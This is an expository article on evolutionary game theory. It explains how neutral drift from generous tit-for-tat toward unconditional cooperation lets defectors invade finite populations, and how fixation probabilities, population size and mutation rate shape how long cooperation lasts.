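# Neutral drift in finite populations and the mutation rate that forgiving cooperation needs

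## What are forgiving strategies, and what is neutral drift?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals who do well leave more offspring or attract more imitators. One of its oldest questions is why individuals cooperate, helping others at some loss to themselves, when those who take help and give none do better. Part of the answer is direct reciprocity, in which two individuals meet repeatedly and each makes help conditional on help received. This cooperation is more stable when the players are forgiving, meaning that they overlook some of their partner's lapses.

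As long as nobody defects, forgiving reciprocators behave exactly like unconditional cooperators and earn the same payoff. Selection then favors neither, and chance alone decides which becomes more common. Biologists call this neutral drift. It threatens cooperation because unconditional cooperators cannot defend themselves against defectors. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that simulated populations typically lose cooperation this way, with reciprocators drifting until they are too lenient. A steady supply of mutants, individuals who try a random strategy, can slow the drift. Researchers have only recently begun to study how large that supply must be in a population of a given size.

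### The donation game

The standard model of cooperation between two players is the donation game. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The player's own payoff is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. Yet a player who switches from cooperation to defection saves 1 whatever the partner does, so in a single round both defect. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The closer the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is to 1, the less the players gain from cooperating and the harder cooperation is to sustain.

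Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. García and van Veelen (2018) explain why in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by comparing always defect (ALLD) with tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose that after every round the pair plays another with probability δ, which gives 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Against a TFT partner, an ALLD player gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards, while a TFT player gets b − c in every round. TFT therefore does at least as well as ALLD against a TFT partner if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, the probability of another round must be at least 1/3.

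For cooperation to last, the players must not know which round is the last. If they know, they both defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Many models avoid this problem by letting the game go on forever and counting the average payoff per round, in which a defector's gain from the first round disappears. Neither an uncertain end nor an infinite game guarantees cooperation, because a player whose partner always defects can still do no better than defect.

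### Strategies as pairs of numbers

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, work mainly with reactive strategies, in which a player responds only to the partner's last move. Such a strategy is fully described by a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. ALLD is (0, 0), always cooperate (ALLC) is (1, 1), and TFT is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) is (1, q), so its players always return cooperation and sometimes forgive a defection. Their value of q is called their generosity and serves as a measure of forgiveness.

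A memory-1 strategy has four numbers, because it depends on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's. The best-known example is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), in which players repeat their last move after a good payoff and change it after a bad one. A reciprocator is any strategy that cooperates with cooperators and withdraws at least some cooperation from defectors. This includes TFT, WSLS and GTFT with q below 1, but not ALLC.

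Forgiveness is useful because players make mistakes. Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The partner copies the defection in the next round, while the player who slipped returns to cooperating. The roles then reverse every round until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, call these episodes vendettas. Even if mistakes are very rare, two TFT players end up with an average payoff as low as that of two players who choose at random, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes. GTFT players break off the vendetta with probability q at each turn, so one slip provokes (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, which is nine at q = 0.1 and two at q = 1/3.

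Generosity has an upper limit, because defectors benefit from it too. An ALLD player facing a GTFT partner receives b in a share q of the rounds and averages bq, whereas two GTFT players average b − c. Defectors therefore do no better than cooperators as long as q ≤ 1 − c/b. At c/b = 1/3 players can forgive up to two defections in three, at c/b = 0.7 three in ten, and at c/b = 0.95 only one in twenty. Baek and colleagues use the name GTFT only for the strategy exactly at this limit, while Tkadlec and colleagues let q vary. The wider usage is more convenient when generosity itself can drift.

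### Why the payoffs are equal

Take any player who cooperates in a share y of the rounds against a GTFT partner. The partner cooperates in a share q + (1 − q)y of them, so the player's average payoff is

b[q + (1 − q)y] − cy.

The player's strategy affects this formula only through y. Anyone who never defects first has y = 1 and earns b − c, whether they are an unconditional cooperator, a TFT player or a GTFT player with some other level of generosity. These players also earn b − c against each other, so they all earn the same payoff in any mixture of these strategies.

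Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) proved a general version in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. It covers games in which each payoff is the sum of two parts, one from each player's action, and reactive strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone. Against such a strategy, all opponents who use only the actions its users play among themselves earn the same payoff, even if they remember many rounds. For GTFT within its limit of generosity, the only such action is cooperation.

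Mistakes break the tie slightly in ALLC's favour. A GTFT player sometimes punishes an accident and so cooperates slightly less than an ALLC player does. As long as q is clearly below 1 − c/b, by the formula, whoever cooperates more earns more. With b = 1, c = 0.7, q = 0.1 and one mistake per thousand moves, a lone ALLC player among GTFT players earns about 0.002 more per round than they do. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports a similar loss of exact neutrality for games in which the players take turns. Neutrality is therefore an approximation, but a close one when mistakes are rare.

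Game theorists distinguish two degrees of stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, every rare mutant does strictly worse. It is neutrally stable if no rare mutant does better, though some may do equally well. García and van Veelen point out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies but no evolutionarily stable ones. For example, in a sufficiently long game, a population of TFT players can keep out a few defectors, but it can't keep out ALLC players, who do just as well as everybody else.

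In an infinitely large population, this gap would hardly matter. Under the replicator equation, the usual equation for that case, a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage, so a mixture of equally good strategies stays the same. In a finite population, the mixture can change. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated 20 players choosing among TFT, ALLC and ALLD and found that the population spent a significant amount of its time moving between TFT and ALLC through mixtures of the two.

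### A finite population, step by step

The model of Tkadlec and colleagues has a fixed number of players, N, and repeats the following steps:

1. Every player plays the repeated game with each of the other N − 1 players and receives the average of the resulting payoffs.
2. A focal player gets the chance to revise strategy. With probability u, the mutation rate, the player adopts a strategy at random, without looking at payoffs.
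3. With probability 1 − u, the player picks a random member of the population as a role model and copies that member's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where the payoff difference is the role model's payoff minus the focal player's.

β is the selection intensity. At β = 0, payoffs are irrelevant and players copy their role models half the time. At β = 10, a common choice when b = 1, a player copies a role model who earns 0.1 more with probability 0.73 and one who earns 0.1 less with probability 0.27. Players therefore sometimes copy a lower earner or fail to copy a higher one, but they make these errors less often as β or the payoff difference grows. When two players have equal payoffs, the probability is one half for any β, so strong selection does not prevent neutral drift. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) set out this scheme as "pairwise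 comparison", using a formula from statistical physics, where β corresponds to an inverse temperature.

Update steps of this kind can represent learning or death and birth. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, allow both interpretations of a similar model. They also highlight the product Nu, the rate at which the whole population produces mutants. With N = 100 players and u = 0.01, one new mutant appears per generation on average.

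A generation means one chance to revise per player, but models differ in when players revise. In a Moran-type model, one randomly chosen player revises at each step, so a generation takes N steps. In a Wright–Fisher-type model, all players revise at once, using the same set of payoffs, so each step is a generation. Tkadlec and colleagues use one-at-a-time updating for their calculations and all-at-once updating, which runs faster, for their simulations. They obtain similar results with both. The names come from population genetics, where one individual in the standard Moran process reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random individual. In the standard Wright–Fisher process, a whole new generation replaces the old one. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, observe that the composition of the population can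 change much faster in the Wright–Fisher process, since everyone could in principle descend from a single ancestor after one generation.

### The chance that a neutral mutant takes over

If one mutant appears and no others follow, its strategy eventually either dies out or takes over the population. The probability that it takes over is the mutant's fixation probability, which is 1/N for a neutral mutant.

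A symmetry argument shows this. If all N players start with different surnames, and whoever copies another player's strategy also takes that player's surname, then surnames disappear over time and none comes back, so eventually everybody has the same one. Since all payoffs are equal, each player is equally likely to be its source. The mutant is one of the N players, so its chance is 1/N. By the same reasoning, a neutral strategy with i users takes over with probability i/N. The argument holds for both ways of updating.

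If payoffs differ, the calculation needs more care. For one-at-a-time updating, Traulsen and Hauert derive the fixation probability as

1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{N−1}),

where γ_j is the probability of losing a mutant, divided by the probability of gaining one, when there are j of them. For neutral mutants every γ is 1, the denominator adds up to N, and 1/N comes out again. In the imitation process γ_j equals exp(−β × the mutants' payoff advantage), and this makes the result very sensitive to small differences. With N = 100 and β = 10, a neutral mutant takes over in 1 case out of 100. A constant payoff advantage of just 0.01 raises the chance to 9.5 per cent, and a disadvantage of 0.01 cuts it to about 5 in a million. Anything that puts unconditional cooperators at even a slight disadvantage could therefore matter a good deal.

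In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues say that selection favours a mutant's takeover if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N, where N is the population size. They call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a population of that size if a single mutant has both a lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. GTFT meets neither condition against ALLC, because a single ALLC mutant has the same fitness as the GTFT residents and a fixation probability of exactly 1/N.

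### How long a takeover lasts

When a neutral mutant does take over, the process takes a number of generations proportional to N. While both strategies are common, chance changes the number of players using the mutant strategy by on the order of √N per generation. These changes are as likely to be increases as decreases, so they partly cancel, and the net change after t generations is only about √(Nt). It therefore takes about N generations for the net change to reach N.

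Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, give the exact average fixation time for one-at-a-time imitation as 2N(N − 1) steps, or 2(N − 1) generations. The standard Moran process takes half as long, because imitators with equal payoffs copy at only half their opportunities. All-at-once imitation is slower than one-at-a-time imitation. The variance of its change per generation is three quarters of that in the standard Wright–Fisher process, so fixation takes a third longer than in that process.

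| Process | Steps per generation | Average neutral takeover, in generations | With N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Moran | N | N − 1 | 99 |
| Imitation, one at a time | N | 2(N − 1) | 198 |
| Standard Wright–Fisher | 1 | about 2N | about 200 |
| Imitation, all at once | 1 | about 8N/3 | about 267 |

Suppose a population has 99 GTFT players and one ALLC mutant, players imitate one at a time, and mutation is so rare that no other mutant arrives before the population is uniform again. Everybody cooperates and earns b − c. At first, the number of ALLC players stays the same in 99 steps out of 100, usually because the step pairs two GTFT players. The first change comes after about one generation and is as likely to remove the mutant as to add a second. One mutant in ten ever reaches 10 copies, and one in fifty reaches 50. By Altrock and Traulsen's formula, the population becomes uniform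 again after about ten generations on average. In 99 runs out of 100, it is then all GTFT.

The hundredth run lasts 198 generations on average. The number of ALLC players wanders up and down, spending an average of two generations at each value from 1 to 99. Nobody defects and no payoff changes during the run, so an observer who recorded only the players' moves would notice nothing. But the new population would give a defector the benefit b in every round, whereas the original population, with q = 0.1, would have given it in one round out of ten.

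## How does drift open the door to defectors?

Defectors start to profit once unconditional cooperators (ALLC) make up a large enough share of the population, which can happen long before everybody has become one. The higher the cost of cooperation, the smaller this share needs to be.

### The invasion threshold

Tkadlec and colleagues use b = 1, c = 0.7 and q = 0.1 in a reduced model with only ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. With these values, residents of a GTFT population earn 0.3 per round. A lone ALLD player gets help in one round out of ten and earns 0.1. At β = 10, the defector copies a GTFT role model with probability 0.88, while a GTFT player copies the defector with probability 0.12, so defection usually dies out quickly.

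As ALLC drifts upward, everybody still cooperates and earns 0.3, but the next defector will find more players to exploit. A defector would earn 0.19 with 10 per cent ALLC and 0.28 with 20 per cent. With 30 per cent it would earn 0.37, which is more than the residents earn.

To find the exact threshold, let x be the share of GTFT players and 1 − x the share of ALLC players. A rare ALLD player receives b in a fraction q of the rounds against GTFT and in every round against ALLC, which gives an average payoff of

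b[xq + (1 − x)] = b[1 − x(1 − q)].

The others earn b − c, if we ignore what they lose to the rare defector. ALLD therefore gains when b[1 − x(1 − q)] > b − c, which simplifies to

x < c/(b(1 − q)).

With c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so 22 per cent ALLC is enough for defectors to invade. With c = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.33, so ALLC has to reach two thirds of the population. In a population of 100, the residents' losses to a single defector raise these thresholds by only about a percentage point.

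Cooperation is safer when its cost, c, is low because residents earn more. At c = 0.3 they earn 0.7 per round, and a defector has to exploit many players to beat that. ALLC therefore has to drift further before defectors can invade. A neutral strategy that starts with one player has a 1/k chance of ever reaching k players. In a population of 100, about one ALLC mutant in 22 spreads far enough for defectors to invade at c = 0.7, compared with one in 67 at c = 0.3.

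### Invasion and takeover

A defector who can invade can't necessarily take over. As ALLD spreads, it hurts ALLC players most, because they never stop helping. Under the replicator equation, GTFT's share grows whenever its payoff is above the population average. If z is the share of ALLD, the payoffs of the three strategies give this difference as

z[(1 − q)(b − c)x − cq].

GTFT therefore grows whenever x is above cq/((1 − q)(b − c)), regardless of how the other players are divided between ALLC and ALLD. This second threshold is much lower than the first unless q is close to its upper limit of 1 − c/b.

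| c/b | q | ALLD gains when GTFT is below | ALLD can take over when GTFT is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 78% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 96% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 99% | 79% |

Suppose c = 0.7, q = 0.1 and half the population is GTFT when a few defectors arrive. Under the replicator equation, ALLD rises to about 27 per cent, mostly by displacing ALLC, then disappears because too few players are left to exploit. The population ends up with about 98 per cent GTFT, so the failed invasion reverses the drift.

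*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) reports the same pattern for TFT, where q = 0 and the takeover threshold is zero. In its infinite population without mutation, ALLD almost always goes extinct and a mixture of TFT and ALLC remains. In a finite population the boundary is less sharp because chance can eliminate GTFT during the invasion. Strong selection also shifts the boundary somewhat. The greatest danger comes from long periods without defectors, when ALLC can drift far past the first threshold.

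Tkadlec and colleagues tested how much ALLC matters by replacing it in their model with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation was then high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, even though the supply of defectors had doubled, whereas defection prevailed at such rates when the model included ALLC. In this small set of strategies, then, defectors depend on ALLC to invade.

### Generosity drifts too

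When more strategies are available, drift can let defectors invade even without ALLC. Any two strategies (1, q) with different values of q are neutral towards each other, just as GTFT and ALLC are. In any mixture of them, a rare defector earns b times the average generosity, while the residents earn b − c. Defectors therefore gain when average generosity exceeds 1 − c/b. The threshold for x is a special case, because a mixture of GTFT and ALLC has an average generosity of xq + (1 − x).

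At c/b = 0.7, the limit on the population's average q is 0.3. A population in which everyone has q = 0.35 is just as open to defectors as one with 72 per cent GTFT at q = 0.1 and 28 per cent ALLC. The uniform population can reach q = 0.35 through many small changes, without any unconditional cooperators.

Tkadlec and colleagues represent reactive strategies as points in a square, with p on one axis and q on the other, and observe that the population can drift freely along the edge p = 1. Along this edge, imitation is as likely to lower average generosity as to raise it. If average generosity falls back below the limit before a defector appears, the drift does not harm cooperation.

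Unlike drift, mutation pulls q towards the average of the new values. If these are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, their average is one half, which is above the limit whenever c/b is more than 0.5. The fraction of the edge open to defectors is c/b, so it is 30 per cent at c/b = 0.3, 70 per cent at 0.7 and 95 per cent at 0.95. Even so, in the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues, the cooperative strategies that are more common than chance would predict lie within the limit. Payoffs among cooperators don't limit generosity, but populations that become too generous tend not to last.

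Players who also remember their own last move can drift in more ways. Nowak cites an analysis by LaPorte and colleagues of memory-1 strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation. Among themselves, these players earn b − c, whatever they would do after the other three outcomes. Only two of those responses matter against ALLD: the probability r of cooperating after being exploited and the probability s of cooperating after mutual defection. The defector receives cooperation in a share s/(1 − r + s) of the rounds. Either r or s can drift upward until that share exceeds 1 − c/b, at which point ALLD earns more than b − c.

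### When selection does the pushing

Neutrality requires that everyone always cooperates and that every strategy has the same payoff deduction for its use. If players make mistakes, the payoffs differ, and for TFT they differ a lot.

With c = 0.7 and very rare mistakes, two TFT players average only 0.15 per round because they keep retaliating after a mistake, while an ALLC player among them earns almost 0.3. A single ALLC mutant in a population of 100 TFT players therefore has about a three in four chance of taking over at β = 10, according to the formula for fixation probability, compared with one in a hundred for a neutral mutant. Baek and colleagues describe this sequence for deterministic reactive strategies, in which ALLC replaces TFT and defectors quickly undermine ALLC.

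ALLC's advantage over GTFT is far smaller. With q = 0.1 and one mistake per thousand moves, it starts at 0.002 and shrinks as ALLC spreads, but it lasts until GTFT is down to about 26 per cent, well past the point where defectors start to gain. Among 100 players, this advantage raises the chance that one ALLC mutant's descendants reach a 22 per cent share of the population from about 4.5 to 5.4 per cent. Among 1,000 players, it raises that chance from about 0.45 to 1.7 per cent. Drift weakens as the population grows but selection does not, so a model that is nearly neutral at N = 100 may not be at N = 1,000.

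Reciprocity itself may also lower a player's payoff, because a TFT player has to watch the partner and an ALLC player doesn't. When Toupo and colleagues subtracted a small amount from TFT players' payoffs to represent this, the neutral mixtures of TFT and ALLC disappeared. Selection then moved the population steadily from TFT to ALLC, and ALLD eventually took over, however small the deduction. The model had an infinite population and no mutation, so chance played no part.

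Chance and selection have the same result here but call for different remedies. Any steady advantage for reciprocators helps against pure drift, but when mistakes or costs already put them at a disadvantage, the advantage has to be larger than that disadvantage.

### Indirect invasion

García and van Veelen call the path from TFT through ALLC to ALLD an indirect invasion. ALLD can't invade TFT directly, but it can once ALLC, a neutral mutant, has become common. Their main example uses payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, with a probability of 3/4 that the game continues after each round. ALLD then earns an average of 3 per game against TFT and 12 against ALLC, while the cooperators earn 8 from each other. Rare defectors therefore earn more than the cooperators once TFT falls below 4/9 of the population.

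The same kind of path can lead out of defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner, is neutral in a population of ALLD players because it never cooperates with them. If a third strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner, it and suspicious tit-for-tat both cooperate from the second round on. The third strategy loses 1.75 on average against ALLD but earns 5 against suspicious tit-for-tat, so it gains overall once suspicious players exceed about 26 per cent of the population.

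*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that such paths always exist if the game is likely enough to continue. For every equilibrium, meaning a strategy that no player gains by abandoning alone, some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The result covers any game with a conflict between individual and collective interests, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

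A neutral mutant is easy to construct for cooperative equilibria. A threat of punishment keeps the residents cooperating, but nobody carries it out while everybody behaves as expected. A mutant who has dropped the threat therefore plays exactly like the residents and earns the same payoff. ALLD can then exploit the mutant. More sophisticated players have the same problem, because there is always a mutant who would fail to carry out the punishment, however complicated it is.

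García and van Veelen also tested whether populations use these exits. They simulated strategies as finite automata, machines that change state depending on the partner's moves. Mutation could change actions or transitions and add or delete states, with no limit on the number of states. The researchers classified each departure from an equilibrium by whether a neutral mutant had first made it possible, counting a chain of neutral replacements as a single indirect invasion. Indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of departures in populations above 500, and up to all of them at 1,000.

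The share rises with population size because a mutant with a disadvantage needs a long run of luck to take over, and its chance of doing so falls roughly exponentially with N, while a neutral mutant's chance falls only as 1/N. However, their simulations used low mutation rates, with about one mutation per ten thousand players per generation in the published examples, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't show how populations behave when many mutants are present at once.

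### The older instability theorems

Doubts about the stability of reciprocity long predate these simulations. In 1984 Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein showed that no pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because neutral mutants such as ALLC are always available. The result applies to TFT, which had won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament and looked stable.

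Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, considered several kinds of mutants at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* gives their condition: if a mutant does as well against the residents as the residents do against each other, the residents must do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy.

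TFT fails this test. Suppose some mutants play tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after two defections in a row, and others play suspicious tit-for-tat. A TFT player and a suspicious player take turns defecting, which gives each about (b − c)/2 per round. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the suspicious player's opening defection, so the two cooperate from then on and each earns nearly b − c per round. Tit-for-two-tats therefore gains on TFT. Players who defect every other round can in turn exploit tit-for-two-tats, because they never defect twice in a row.

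The argument extends to every pure strategy, because some sequences of moves never occur when residents play each other. A mutant that differs from the residents only in how it reacts to one of these sequences is neutral. A third strategy can then produce that sequence and reward the mutant's reaction.

Neutral stability is a weaker requirement, and Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that a great many strategies meet it. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), they concluded that part of Axelrod's evolutionary account was false, but that retaliatory conditional cooperators have an advantage in one specific sense under a standard evolutionary dynamic.

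### Can mistakes restore stability?

Robert Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) replied to the instability theorem. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every sequence of moves occurs now and then. Previously hidden differences between strategies then affect payoffs, so a mutant that has dropped a punishment is no longer exactly neutral. Boyd showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD and a modified version of TFT both meet this condition.

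GTFT with q below 1 − c/b doesn't meet Boyd's condition. After a partner's accidental defection, the best response to another GTFT player is to keep cooperating, but GTFT players often retaliate. Mistakes therefore give ALLC an advantage over GTFT, while they protect other reciprocal strategies, possibly including win-stay, lose-shift. Even where Boyd's condition holds, rare mistakes produce only small payoff differences, which drift can easily outweigh in a small population, so his result removes exact payoff ties but doesn't guarantee that cooperation lasts.

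Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, added complexity costs by subtracting a small amount from each automaton's payoff for every state it has. A punishment that is never used then lowers the payoff without any benefit, so mutants without it do better. The only strategies that remain neutrally stable are ones that defect in the first round. Some of these go on to cooperate, and their early defection makes regular use of the states needed for punishment.

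Populations can still leave these cooperative strategies, because a mutant can stop punishing by rewiring its existing states, which adds no fee. ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this model, yet when the fee was small, simulated populations left it through almost neutral mutants and visited a range of cooperation levels. A strategy's formal stability is thus a poor guide to how long a finite population will keep it.

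### Defectors have the same weakness

The instability theorems apply to defectors as much as to cooperators, as Nowak and Tkadlec et al. both emphasise. Players with reactive strategies (p, 0), where p is below 1, all end up defecting against each other and earn nothing, so p can drift just as generosity does among cooperators. An ALLC mutant among them earns bp − c, which is positive once p exceeds c/b, so upward drift in p can let cooperators invade.

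Defectors are safe from ALLC over a stretch of length c/b along their edge, while GTFT players are safe from ALLD over a stretch of length 1 − c/b along theirs. The stretches are equal at c/b = 0.5, but the defectors' stretch is more than twice as long at 0.7 and nineteen times as long at 0.95. Cooperation therefore starts at a disadvantage when its cost is high relative to its benefit. How much time a population spends cooperating also depends on how often the right mutants appear and how likely each is to spread.

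## What happens when mutation is very rare?

When mutations are very rare, each mutant takes over or dies out before the next appears. In this rare-mutation limit, researchers can calculate how much of the time a population cooperates or defects without simulating it. The result depends heavily on how forgiving the reciprocators are. If the available strategies are GTFT, ALLC and ALLD, a large enough population defects almost all the time, however little a player gives up by cooperating. If TFT replaces GTFT and nobody makes mistakes, the population can cooperate almost all the time.

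### Jumps between uniform populations

Most of this work relies on a method from Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*. A population with very rare mutants is uniform nearly all the time. The method leaves out the brief periods in which strategies are mixed and treats the population as jumping from one uniform state to another:

1. For every pair of strategies, calculate the fixation probability of a single mutant among residents who use the other strategy.
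2. Multiply it by the rate at which that kind of mutant appears. This gives the rate of jumps from the residents' strategy to the mutant's.
3. Find the shares of time at which the jumps into each uniform state balance the jumps out of it.

With three strategies this takes six fixation probabilities. A full description of 100 players would have to keep track of 5,151 possible mixtures.

Fudenberg and Imhof proved that the true shares of time approach the calculated ones as the mutation rate falls to zero. Mixtures of two strategies take up a share of time proportional to the mutation rate, and mixtures of three or more take up even less. McAvoy (2015) later gave another proof in *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”*, which also covers processes in which the population can't reach every state from every other.

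In the limit of rare mutation, the thresholds for mixed populations no longer matter. With c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, defectors gain as soon as ALLC reaches 22 per cent, but no defector arrives until ALLC has either died out or completely replaced GTFT. This also rules out the early, unsuccessful invasions that can push ALLC back when defectors arrive more often.

The overall mutation rate does not affect the result, because halving it slows all jumps equally. The relative rates of different mutations and the size of the population do affect it. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies that are each stable against rare mutants. The whole population uses one of these strategies 22 per cent of the time when N = 10 and 92 per cent when N = 50. With N = 10, another strategy's share of the time rises from 6 to 87 per cent if its users mutate a hundred times less often.

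### GTFT against ALLD

Tkadlec and colleagues apply the method to their model with b = 1, starting with only two strategies, GTFT and ALLD. As long as q is above zero and below 1 − c, residents of either kind do better than a single mutant of the other. A lone GTFT player among defectors loses cq per round by forgiving them, while a lone defector among GTFT players earns 1 − c − q less than they do. Each strategy therefore has to spread by luck until it is common enough for selection to favour it. With c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, selection favours GTFT once it makes up more than about 26 per cent of the population, and ALLD once it makes up more than about 74 per cent.

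The formula for the fixation probability shows how unlikely this is. Each of its ratios γ₁, γ₂ and so on is an exponential of the mutants' payoff disadvantage, so multiplying the ratios adds up the disadvantages. In a large population, the largest product determines the result, and it runs from the first mutant to the break-even point.

The disadvantage shrinks in a straight line as the mutants spread, so the sum is the area of a triangle: half the initial disadvantage, times the break-even share, times N. For GTFT mutants the initial disadvantage is cq and the break-even share is cq/((1 − q)(1 − c)). Their chance of taking over an ALLD population is therefore roughly

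exp(−βN(cq)²/(2(1 − q)(1 − c))).

For an ALLD mutant in a GTFT population, the initial disadvantage is 1 − c − q, and the same reasoning gives roughly

exp(−βN(1 − c − q)²/(2(1 − q)(1 − c))).

Both chances shrink exponentially as N grows, so even a small difference between the exponents ends up deciding where the population spends its time. GTFT takes over more easily if cq is less than 1 − c − q, which simplifies to

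q < (1 − c)/(1 + c).

Below this limit, cooperation tends to 100 per cent as the population grows, and above it, cooperation tends to zero. The condition for cooperation holds exactly when GTFT players earn more than ALLD players in a population split evenly between them.

This limit is stricter than the one for keeping out rare defectors. At c = 0.7, GTFT players can resist rare defectors up to q = 0.3, but the population ends up mostly cooperative only if q is below about 0.18. At c = 0.95, the two limits are 0.05 and 0.026. When GTFT players are rare, more forgiving ones lose more to defectors, which makes it harder for cooperation to return.

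With N = 100, β = 10, c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the chance that a defector takes over a GTFT population is about exp(−74), or less than one in 10³². The chance that a GTFT player takes over a defecting population is about exp(−9), or one in 9,000. The exponential is only a rough guide here, because the complete formula adds up many products of similar size near the break-even point. That formula gives GTFT a chance of one in 225,000. Defectors are still so much less likely to take over that a population with only these two strategies would practically always cooperate.

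### Adding unconditional cooperators

Adding ALLC reverses this result, because it lets the population get from GTFT to ALLD without crossing any barrier. The table gives the fixation probabilities for the same values of N, β, c and q.

| Residents | Mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| GTFT | ALLD | about 5 in 10³³ |
| GTFT | ALLC | 1 in 100 |
| ALLC | GTFT | 1 in 100 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 99.9% |
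| ALLD | GTFT | 1 in 225,000 |
| ALLD | ALLC | about exp(−700) |

Suppose mutants are equally likely to adopt any of the three strategies. A GTFT population then lasts for about 300 mutations on average before ALLC replaces it. The ALLC population lasts for about three mutations, and defectors almost always replace it. The ALLD population lasts for about 675,000 mutations before GTFT returns. The population therefore consists of ALLD players 99.95 per cent of the time, or about 99 per cent with the rougher estimate of exp(−9) for GTFT's return. Almost every collapse of cooperation passes through ALLC, even though ALLC populations exist for less than a thousandth of one per cent of the time.

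Tkadlec and colleagues proved that cooperation tends to zero as N grows, for every c and q strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof compares routes between the uniform states. With three strategies, the time spent at each state is proportional to a sum of three products. Each product multiplies the chances of two jumps that together lead to that state from the other two. One of ALLD's products multiplies the chance of a jump from GTFT to ALLC, which is 1/N, by the chance of a jump from ALLC to ALLD, which stays high however large the population is. If q is below 1 − c, each of the other eight products contains at least one exponentially small factor, so this one outweighs them all in a large population. If q is 1 − c or more, defectors can invade GTFT directly, without going through ALLC.

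In this model, larger populations do worse:

| Population size | GTFT to ALLC | ALLD back to GTFT | Time at ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 21 | 64% |
| 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 72 | 77% |
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,700 | 97% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 225,000 | 99.95% |
| 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2.8 billion | over 99.9999% |

A larger population protects GTFT somewhat, because a neutral mutant is less likely to take over. But this chance falls only as 1/N, while the chance of returning from ALLD falls exponentially. Stronger selection has a similar effect, since the exponents depend on βN. With N = 100 and β = 1, the population is all ALLD only about 53 per cent of the time.

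The theorem doesn't give the population size at which defection prevails, and that size may be very large when cooperation requires little sacrifice. At c = 0.3 and q = 0.1, again with β = 10, GTFT players lose so little to defectors that a population of 100 still cooperates about 81 per cent of the time. In a population of 1,000, everyone plays ALLD 98 per cent of the time.

The theorem also depends on the order of two limits. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, stress that the mutation rate u must go to zero before the population size N grows. In the opposite order, the population need not be close to uniform. If u stays fixed while N grows, mutants appear more often in the population as a whole, and eventually they no longer arrive one at a time. The unfavorable result for large populations therefore applies only where Nu stays very small.

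### Why tit-for-tat can win

The best-known result in this limit is much more favourable to cooperation. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations with the strategies ALLD, TFT and ALLC. The populations cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. Although ALLD was the only strategy that did strictly better against itself than any mutant did against it, the average population over the long run could consist entirely of TFT.

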